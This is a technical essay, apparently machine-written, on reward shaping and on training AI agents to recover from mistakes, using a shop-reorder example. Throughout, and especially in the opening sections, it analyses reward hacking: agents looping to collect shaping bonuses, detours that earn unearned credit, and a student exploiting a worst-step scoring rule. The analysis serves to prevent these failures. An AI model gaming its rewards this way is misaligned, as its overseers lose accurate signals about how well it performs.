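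Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. When they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, it rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 meters. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

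Klassen's slides reduce the problem to a row of positions. Each move scores −1, and reaching the goal scores 100. With a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal, a move forward scores 2 and a move back scores −1, so each round trip scores 1. If nothing limits the length of the run, the agent can score more by repeating round trips than by reaching the goal.

Giving each bonus only once stops an agent from collecting it repeatedly, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that one-time bonuses can still change which runs an agent prefers. For example, a single bonus of 0.28 for leaving the reorder form would make one deliberate mistake worthwhile.

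### Charging for lost ground

The remedy is to take the bonus back when the agent loses ground. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give the general form. A developer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this reward to every step from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor for later rewards. Adding up these rewards over a run of T steps, with the usual discounting, gives

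F₀ + γF₁ + … + γ^(T−1)F_(T−1) = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of all states between the first and the last cancel, because one step adds each potential and the next subtracts it. If the final state has a potential of zero, the added rewards total −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. They therefore change every policy's expected return from a given start by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

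The same argument works from the middle of a run. If Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, its value with the added rewards is

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Since Φ(s) doesn't depend on the action, the ranking of the actions in s stays the same. Klassen notes that this holds for any policy, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal too. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other change, apart from rescaling the original reward, can make a worse policy look best in some environment, unless the developer can assume more about the environment.

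An agent that goes around a loop ends with the potential it started with, so with γ = 1 the added rewards sum to zero, as lecture slides from Brown University (2024) point out. In Klassen's row of positions, if the potential rises by 3 per position, a move forward scores +2 and a move back scores −4. A round trip totals −2, the same as without the added rewards.

The potential can be inaccurate without changing the best policy, but a good one makes learning easier. If Φ(s) equals the best achievable return from s, a mistake immediately lowers the agent's reward, and the agent can choose well by looking one step ahead. Ng and colleagues built rougher potentials from the distance to the goal and the number of subgoals completed.

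### Discounts and changing estimates

The discount in the added reward has to match the one used for the rest of the return, as *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) also requires. Suppose the form has a potential of 0.30 and the order page 0.60, ignoring the turns used. A developer discounts returns with γ = 0.9 but scores each step by the plain difference in potential. An agent on the form earns 0.30 for going Back and loses 0.30 for pressing Reorder again, but the loss comes one step later and counts as only 0.27, so each round trip earns 0.03. If the added reward also uses γ = 0.9, Back earns 0.24 and Reorder loses 0.33, or 0.297 after discounting, so the round trip loses 0.057. That loss exactly offsets what the agent gains by delaying later penalties.

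*SHAPE* (2026), a method for training models to reason, instead uses a discount that depends on the length of each passage, to discourage long passages that make little progress. A long explanation of a mistake would then earn less than a brief correction. But the guarantee that the best policy stays unchanged applies only if the final reward has the same discount.

Potentials can also change during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) states that the classical guarantee assumes a fixed potential, while estimates of success keep improving as a model trains. Suppose a trainer values the form at 0.30 when scoring Reorder and at 0.20 when scoring Back. Reorder gets −0.30 and Back gets +0.38, so the detour earns 0.08. Using the same estimate of the form for both steps prevents this. *HarnessMDP* (2026), a method for controlling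 the software around a language-model agent, proves that the potential can differ from turn to turn if each step starts from the value at which the previous one ended. Its experiments set every potential to zero, so they don't test whether such rewards help.

### What happens at the end of the run

Suppose the agent types the new address, which raises its potential to 0.90, and then stops without saving. If the final potential stays at 0.90, the steps since the order page receive a total of 0.30 even though the task failed. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step normally subtracts the potential added by the step before it, but no step follows the last one to do this. Setting the final potential to zero subtracts 0.90 when the agent stops.

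*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) observes that when only reaching the goal earns a reward, this gives all runs that miss it the same return, however close they came. To avoid this drawback, the paper's method leaves the final potential in place and gives up the guarantee.

The effect on training also depends on how the trainer uses the scores. The table continues Run B from the order page, with γ = 1 and a final potential of zero.

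| What training uses as the label | Reorder | Back |
|---|---|---|
| The step's own score | −0.30 | +0.28 |
| Sum from that step to the end, if the run succeeds | +0.40 | +0.70 |
| Sum from that step to the end, if the run fails | −0.60 | −0.30 |
| Sum over the whole run, if it succeeds | +0.40 | +0.40 |

As with Xi and colleagues' advantage estimates, summing the scores to the end of a successful run can give Reorder a positive label, although its labels average −0.30 over many runs. Summing over the whole run adds the same amount to every run of the task, so the scores make no difference to GRPO.

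Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *Tev*, keep the final potential for this reason. They generated 1,170 computing and mathematics tasks from complete hidden specifications, so a program can check how much of the work in the agent's files is correct. This gives a progress score Φ between 0 and 1, which falls if the agent destroys finished work. The reward for a run is

1 if the task passes, otherwise 0, + 0.25 × Φ(final files)

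Without the progress term, a model that solves 5% of attempts would fail all eight attempts in a group 66% of the time, and those groups would give GRPO no training signal. The progress term distinguishes between the attempts in one group of eight that all failed a data warehouse task. Two submitted incomplete work, five ran out of context, and one finished the warehouse but never submitted it.

A run that damages its files and repairs them gets the same reward as one that never damaged them, and going in circles adds no reward. But under GRPO, Back gets no label of its own. The rule also changes what the agent should aim for. Suppose the agent can stop with Φ = 0.9 or try a final repair that either passes or ruins everything. Stopping gives a reward of 0.225, so it is the better choice unless the repair has at least an 18% chance of working.

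The trained 27-billion-parameter model solved 28% of one set of tasks at least once in five attempts, 65% more tasks than its base model. That comparison measures the combined effect of the new tasks and the reward, and doesn't show whether the model recovers from mistakes more often.

### Scoring a run by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, score a solution by its worst step. If a process reward model gives the steps scores r₁ to rₙ, and step w has the lowest, the return for step t is

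the lowest of rₜ, …, rₙ if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

Suppose a reward model gives Reorder −0.6 and every correct step 0.5. In Run B, opening the list, opening the order and pressing Reorder all get −0.6, while Back, Edit, typing and Save get zero. A run that stops on the form gets the same score as the run that recovered, because its worst step is also −0.6. Training compares the zeros with scores from other attempts, so it may still encourage the steps after Reorder, but it would encourage wandering around the form as much as pressing Back.

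The researchers had two reasons for the rule. Developers who use reward models to choose among finished solutions often compare the solutions' lowest step scores, so training on the minimum matches that use. The second reason is that sums grow with the number of steps. In one of their examples, the reward model scored introductory thinking higher than attempts at the solution, and training on the sum taught the student to think without solving anything.

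They tested the rule only on mathematics, with three Qwen2.5 models and a reward model trained on human judgments of each step. The table shows the average of five tests for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Training signal | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 39.5 |
| Final answers only | 48.3 |
| Step scores, summed | About 30 after 80 updates |
| Step scores, worst step | 48.3 |
| Worst step, plus final answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 |

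The paper reports an average of 49.3 for the worst-step rule alone, but the five scores it lists average 48.3. The evidence against summing is strong, because training with it collapsed after 25 updates. There is only weak evidence that the worst step is a better signal than the final answer. Adding some final answers gained five points, but 4.5 came from one test, AMC23. Without any final answers, the student also learned to exploit the worst-step rule after about 270 updates.

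The comparison also omits the alternative most relevant to recovery, which is to score each step by how much it changes the chance of success. Cheng and colleagues summed judgments of whether each step was correct, so ten correct steps earned ten rewards. Changes in the chance of success can never add up to more than 1, however many steps the run has, and they still give Back credit for the repair. The researchers note that backtracking and checking can improve reasoning. Their combined method can reward a repaired solution through its final answer, but only on the problems where training uses the answer.

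### Whose chance of success?

A chance of success always belongs to a particular agent. The table adds two invented agents to the original one.

| Agent that continues | Order page | Form | After Back | Reorder | Back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| Original | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.58 | −0.30 | +0.28 |
| Very weak | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 | +0.01 |

The strong agent would almost certainly press Back anyway, so opening the form barely lowers its chance of success and leaving the form barely raises it. The very weak agent usually fails either way. Zhang argues that a step's credit has no definite meaning until the researcher states, among other things, which policy continues the run.

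For training, scoring steps by the student's own chances of success shows which repairs it still needs to learn. Suppose it fails whenever it doesn't press Back on the form. If it presses Back 52% of the time, the form is worth 0.52 × 0.58 = 0.30. Once it presses Back 95% of the time, the form is worth 0.55, so Back scores only 0.03 and Reorder scores about −0.05. The penalty for the mistake shrinks as the student gets better at repairing it. That is reasonable when the button only opens a form, but risky if the student will later work in a shop where the same button buys something.

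Using a strong teacher's chances of success would understate both scores from the start, much as the recoverability term u in the DAgger bound is small when the teacher can repair mistakes easily. To compare several agents, a grader needs one fixed policy to continue every run, because otherwise the same press of Reorder would lower each agent's score by a different amount.

### When Back restores only the screen

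In the version of Run B where Reorder places a permanent second order, pressing it cuts the chance of success to zero, and pressing Back doesn't restore it. A scorer given only the screen may give the pages the same values as before. Suppose it also gives 0.75 to the address form and 0.90 to the form with the new address typed in.

| Step | Score from the shop's records | Score from the screen |
|---|---|---|
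| Reorder | −0.60 | −0.30 |
| Back | 0 | +0.28 |
| Edit | 0 | +0.17 |
| Type the address | 0 | +0.15 |
| Save, after which the check fails | 0 | −0.90 |
| Total | −0.60 | −0.60 |

Both columns have the same total because the potentials cancel even when they are wrong. The guarantee about the best policy therefore still holds, but the step labels are wrong. The screen-based scores reward Back for a repair that never happened and give Save most of the penalty. A trainer who uses each step's own score would teach the student to avoid saving. Rewarding progress alone would be worse, since an agent could gain 0.28 per detour and place another order each time.

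Many methods for scoring steps don't account for hidden records. Zhang's survey examined 42 methods in detail and found that only 10 explicitly deal with information missing from what the agent observes. In a simulated shop, a simple check is to compare the records before the mistake with those after the agent uses Back. If they differ, Back hasn't undone the mistake. If the shop allows cancellations, the step that cancels the second order should get the credit.

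Hu, Pramanick and colleagues' progress score has the opposite weakness. It depends on the agent's files, so it would detect damaged work, but opening a menu or form and then closing it would both score zero because neither step changes a file. In their tasks, the relevant work is in those files. An agent that sends emails or buys goods also changes things elsewhere, and a progress score would have to include those changes too.

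### Undoing a mistake or finding something out

An agent may also leave a page and return because it needed information. Suppose the customer asks for delivery to "my work address", and the agent opens the address book, reads the address and goes Back to the order. The sequence of screens is the same as for a mistake and its repair, but the agent now has the address it needs.

| Detour | Before | Away from the order | After Back | Leaving | Back |
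|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder form | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.58 | −0.30 | +0.28 |
| Address book | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 | +0.30 | 0 |

In the useful detour, the agent earns the credit when it reads the address. Going Back earns almost nothing because the agent would nearly always do that once it had what it needed. A potential based only on the current screen would give both detours a total of zero, so looking something up would score the same as wasting two turns.

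The potential can instead depend on the history. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the guarantee to potentials that depend on all the states visited so far. This suits language-model agents, whose state already includes their whole history. To classify a detour, a developer could restore the order page and run the agent repeatedly with and without the detour in its context, allowing the same number of remaining turns each time. If the agent does better with the detour, it learned something useful. If it does worse, the old mistake is still misleading it, even though the page and the records are back to normal.

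### Checking whether a scorer recognizes recovery

A reward model can do well on an error-detection test without being able to score a repair. Cheng and colleagues' model averaged 57.5 on ProcessBench, a 2024 benchmark that measures how well a model finds the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, regardless of how it scores a later correction. They also used PRMBench (2025), which tests detailed error detection.

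Tests of recovery need cases that continue after the mistake. On the reorder form, pressing Back should score higher than pressing Submit. Repeating the detour ten times shouldn't raise the total score, and pressing Back should earn nothing if a permanent order is already in the records. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues run automatic checks on each task they generate, including 14 attempts to cheat that must score zero and a requirement that progress rises along a reference run. A similar check could damage a finished part of the work, then repair it, and confirm that the score falls and returns to its earlier value.

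## Can agents be trained to recover?

Demonstrations rarely show how to recover from a mistake. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found a recovery in only 3.68% of the runs sampled from DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations. Developers who want more examples have to make them. They can join a failed run to a successful one, correct errors that agents made, insert errors on purpose, or bring the agent back to a familiar state before continuing.

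### Joining a failed run to a successful one

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-R*, get both halves of the joined run from the student itself:

1. Explore each task with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries several actions from the same state and favors branches that have scored well or had few visits.
2. Choose a failed branch and a successful one that split from the same state.
3. Have the student read the failed branch and name the first step it can recognize as wrong.
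4. Cut the failed branch after that step, add a short message reflecting on the error, and attach the successful branch from the point where the two split.
5. Train the student on the message and the successful steps, but not on the mistakes.

The researchers repeat this three times, raising the reward that a successful branch must reach from 0.5 to 0.7 and then 1.

The cut comes where the student can detect the error, which may be later than the error itself. In Run B, a weak student might not detect that pressing Reorder was a mistake until it had also pressed Submit on the form. A better student would detect it as soon as the form opened, so its next set of examples would contain earlier corrections.

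However, the joined run never happened. Suppose the agent presses Reorder on the order page in one branch and fails, and presses Edit there in another and succeeds. The joined run goes from the reorder form to a message about the error and then, without a step that presses Back, to pressing Edit, a button the form doesn't have. If Reorder placed a permanent second order, the later pages would still come from a shop with only one order. Yuan and colleagues' definition gives the joined run the same reward as the successful branch, which would be wrong in that case. The student can learn from these runs to admit a mistake and change its plan, but not always how to undo the mistake.

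*STeCa* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead attaches the rest of an expert's run. The student first learns to imitate expert runs, then explores. After each action, the method estimates the chance of success from five continuations. If the estimate is lower than it was after the expert's previous action, the method treats the action as a deviation. GPT-4o is then given the deviation and the expert's action and writes a thought that leads to the expert's action, and the expert's remaining steps complete the example.

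If an action leaves the true chance of success unchanged at 50%, estimates from five continuations before and after it will still show a drop 38% of the time, so many of the corrections may replace harmless actions. But a precise estimate may not matter much here, since the student's average success rate was only 0.8 points lower when GPT-4o scored the steps directly.

It's also unclear how much of this training is practice at recovery. In the paper's training formula, the history ends just before the deviation, and the target is the expert's action with its new thought. For Run B, that would teach the student to press Edit on the order page, much as SCoRe replaces a wrong step, but it wouldn't show the student the form.

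### Correcting real errors and inserting new ones

In *UI-TARS*, Qin, Ye and colleagues (2025) pair error-correction data with reflection data. In the shop, an error-correction example would give Edit as the target on the order page, so that the student learns to avoid the mistake. A reflection example would leave the mistaken Reorder in the history and give Back as the target on the form, so that the student learns what to do after making it. The AndroidWorld score given earlier for UI-TARS-7B reflects all of its training, not just these examples.

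Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *BacktrackAgent*, collect a phone agent's real errors by having it choose an action again at every step of its training tasks. They count an action as wrong if it doesn't match the recorded one, so the search in Run A would be an error here too. On Mobile3M, a collection of tasks from 49 apps, this produced 27,463 wrong actions. They use these to train two additional models:

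- The judger sees the pages before and after an action and decides whether the action helped with the task.
- The reflector sees a rejected action and the page it led to, and proposes another action.

A simple program also rejects actions that are malformed or leave the page unchanged. In use, the agent carries out an action, checks the result, and goes back and chooses again if either check fails.

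Most recordings can't show where a wrong action would have led, so a model has little evidence for deciding whether to undo it. Mobile3M stores the pages that different actions lead to. Checking actions with these pages raised the share of tasks in which the agent reached the right final page from 48.46% to 54.11%, a gain of more than four standard errors on 2,689 tasks. When the researchers instead only drew the action on the old screenshot, for example by marking the button the agent had pressed, success rose to just 49.16%.

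Mobile3M also makes going back unusually easy, because a program can look up the previous page in the stored data. On a live phone, the agent might have to find a Back button, and on the shop's website the second order would still exist after the agent went back. Checking also roughly doubles the time per step.

The other option is to create problems artificially. Chen and Yuille's reformatted examples, described earlier, insert a wrong tool call that changes nothing in the environment. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) instead disturbs the feedback from tools. It compares successful and failed runs under these conditions and extracts reusable "reflection meta-skills", which become examples of self-reflection, recovery and correction in response to the user. The student then trains under noisy conditions with reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation. The paper reports better tool use over long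 tasks and more robustness to noise on six sets of benchmarks. However, the inserted problems have to resemble the errors the agent will make, because learning to question strange tool results may not teach it to notice that it clicked the wrong button.

### Returning to a familiar state first

In RaC, people demonstrate recovery on a real robot. An operator watches the robot work and takes over with virtual-reality controllers when a failure seems near. The operator has to follow two rules:

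- Move the robot back to a kind of position it has been in before, and only then complete the current part of the task.
- End the run there, even if later parts of the task remain.

The operator's screen shows where the robot's grippers spent time in the original demonstrations, which helps the operator guide them back there. In Run B, the operator would press Back, complete the edit from the familiar order page, and stop.

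The return undoes some progress, so a teacher who wanted to finish quickly might skip it. Hu, Wu and colleagues argue that it is easier to learn than a new route from a strange position. There are many acceptable ways to hold a hanger above a shirt, but few ways to get the hanger into the collar. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the robot gets back to a familiar position after a failed attempt with probability q, its eventual chance of success is

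p / (1 − (1 − p)q)

With p = 50% and q = 90%, this is 91%. Over five such parts in a row, the robot would finish 62% of the time, compared with 3% with only one attempt at each. The calculation assumes unlimited attempts, each as good as the last. This assumption does not hold when a mistake does lasting damage, because q is then zero.

The trained robot hung up a shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials after learning from five hours of data. The researchers compare this with a published 75.0% for ALOHA Unleashed, which used about 89 hours. Sixty trials are too few to distinguish the two success rates, and different laboratories ran the tests, but the difference in data is large. RaC also did better than HG-DAgger, in which a person takes over and continues the task without returning first. Part of that lead comes from ending runs early, which helped by itself in a simulated assembly task. Steps far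 beyond the takeover contain less information about the student's own mistakes, as with a teacher's long completions in coding.

Hu, Wu and colleagues also find that success rates rise with the number of recoveries in successful runs, and compare this with language models that do better when they reason for longer. But the data points come from successive rounds of training. Later versions of the robot recover more often and may also be more skilled in other ways, so the correlation doesn't show that more recoveries cause the higher success rates.

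### Does the student learn the mistakes too?

Suppose the training data contain 100 first visits to the order page. The agent presses Edit in 60 of them, and in the other 40 it presses Reorder by mistake and later recovers. A student trained on every step would best fit the data by pressing Reorder on 40% of its first visits. It would learn to recover, but it would also learn to make the mistake, so it would need to recover more often.

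Masking removes this incentive, because Reorder is never a target. Agent-R masks the agent's mistakes, and RaC leaves out the robot's own steps unless the robot finished the whole task without help. The most direct evidence that masking matters is still the coding experiment by Lauffer and colleagues, where removing the mask erased nearly all the gain.

A negative score goes further and makes the mistake less likely. *STeCa* compares its students with others trained without its reward weights or with DPO, the preference training described earlier. The table shows average success rates in the household simulators VirtualHome and ALFWorld, all with the same 7B base model.

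| Training | Average success |
|---|---|
| Cloning expert runs | 62.5% |
| STeCa's data, supervised training only | 69.6% |
| STeCa's data, supervised training and DPO | 70.0% |
| STeCa's data, weighted by reward | 70.9% |

The paper reports 63.3% for cloning, but the four cloning scores average 62.5%. Most of the gain comes with the change of data, and preference training adds only 0.4 points. The weights in the last row are never negative, so they only change how strongly the agent imitates each run and don't penalize any. The data also include successful explorations and the ends of expert runs, so the gain can't be attributed to the corrections alone.

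BacktrackAgent gained somewhat more from penalties. Adding a loss for actions that its checks reject raised success from 52.18% to 54.11%. This is consistent with masking and penalties having different effects. A penalty on Reorder makes the mistake rarer, but it doesn't show the student what to do once the form is open, as an example of pressing Back does.

Recovery data can also teach a student to treat correct actions as mistakes if every training run contains an error and an acknowledgment of it. Wang, Wang and colleagues warn that training only on corrected runs may make correct behavior harder for the student to recognize, so they mix in successful runs. Wu and colleagues train the reflector on all of the wrong actions and 20% of the correct ones, so that it learns to keep a correct action that has been wrongly flagged.

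### Is the gain really in recovery?

An agent's success rate can also rise because it makes fewer mistakes, so Yuan and colleagues tested recovery separately. They took test runs in which the untrained model had scored zero, cut each at a random step, and had other models continue from there. The table compares the results with scores on whole tasks, averaged over WebShop, ScienceWorld and TextCraft. ETO trains on pairs of good and bad runs, while direct revision attaches the correction only at the end of a failed run.

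| Model | From the start | From partway through a failed run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.5 | 22.6 |
| 8B model with ETO | 65.1 | 13.1 |
| 8B model with direct revision | 62.4 | 35.7 |
| 8B model with Agent-R | 70.7 | 46.8 |

Agent-R scores 5.6 points higher than ETO when the agent starts a task from the beginning, and 33.7 points higher when it continues from a failed run. ETO also beats direct revision on whole tasks but does far worse than it after a failure. ETO's training, which teaches an agent to prefer good runs to bad ones, therefore seems to help little once the agent is already in a bad run.

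The second column doesn't measure recovery alone, however. A random cut can fall before the mistake, and then the model only has to do the task correctly. Yet the ETO model, which solved 75% of TextCraft tasks from the start, solved none of the failed ones. These tasks were harder, but that alone may not explain a fall to zero. The histories also came from the untrained model, and a model that has only continued its own kind of history may do worse with an unfamiliar one. Agent-R's training includes bad histories, so its advantage could partly come from being used to them.

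A cleaner test would start each model just before and just after a known mistake, as Lim and colleagues did with phone agents. Wang, Wang and colleagues come closer to this by testing each agent with and without deviations in its history. STeCa's success rate changed little between the two, while other methods' rates changed considerably. With deviations present, STeCa did 14.8% better in relative terms than IPR, the strongest competing method, on unfamiliar VirtualHome tasks. Lim and colleagues gave their phone agents no recovery training, yet the agents kept most of their success rate after a mistake. A fair measure of recovery training would therefore use a model's existing ability to recover as the baseline.

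### Errors made, noticed and repaired

An agent must notice a mistake before it can repair it, so even a clean test of recovery measures both abilities together. Yuan and colleagues measure noticing by how far into a failed run the student gets before it names an error. In WebShop, this distance fell from 11.8 actions before training to 4.7 after two rounds, and in TextCraft it fell from 11.5 to 3.1. But a student that blamed the first action of every run would get the best possible score, so the measure needs a check on whether the named action was wrong.

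Wu and colleagues provide that check for BacktrackAgent. The table divides all of the agent's actions on Mobile3M by whether they matched the recording and whether its own checks rejected them.

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | 8.48% | 10.98% | 19.46% |
| Correct actions | 2.81% | 77.73% | 80.54% |

The agent detected 44% of its errors, and a quarter of the actions it flagged were actually correct. The reflector then corrected 28% of the detected errors, which amounts to 2.37% of all actions. The paper reports that the reflector corrects 38.93% of detected errors, but that figure seems to include correct actions (2.03% of all actions) that were flagged by mistake and stayed correct. The reflector also made another 0.78% of all actions wrong when they had been correct. Overall, the agent corrected 12% of its errors, and the share of wrong actions fell from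 19.5% to 17.9%.

These rates fit into one formula. Let e be the share of actions that are wrong, d the share of errors the agent notices, and r the share of noticed errors it repairs. Let f be the share of correct actions it rejects, and b the share of those it then spoils. The share of actions still wrong at the end is

e(1 − d · r) + (1 − e) · f · b

Here e is 19.5%, d is 44%, r is 28%, f is 3.5% and b is 28%. If the agent detected every error without false alarms but repaired them no better than it does now, 14.0% of its actions would still be wrong. If it detected no more errors than it does now but repaired every one it detected and spoiled nothing, 11.0% would be wrong. So better repairs would help this agent more than better detection, assuming that the errors it misses are about as hard to repair as the ones it detects.

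The same checks could make a stronger agent worse, because it has fewer errors to repair and more correct actions to spoil. If BacktrackAgent's other rates stayed the same, the checks would spoil more actions than they repair once fewer than about 7% of the agent's actions were wrong. At an error rate of 2%, they would repair 0.24% of all its actions and spoil 0.95%. In a study by Im and colleagues, GPT-4.1 had this problem when it reviewed its own phone actions.

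BacktrackAgent uses a 7B model from 2024, so its rates are weak evidence about the agents of 2026. Those agents may notice far more of their errors, but to know whether the checking helps, their developers would still have to measure false alarms, spoiled actions, and errors that leave no trace on the screen. BacktrackAgent's judger compares the pages before and after an action. If pressing Reorder placed a second order but left the order page looking the same, the program that rejects actions with no visible effect would raise an alarm. The agent would then go back and press Edit, and the checks would record a successful repair even though the second order had been placed.
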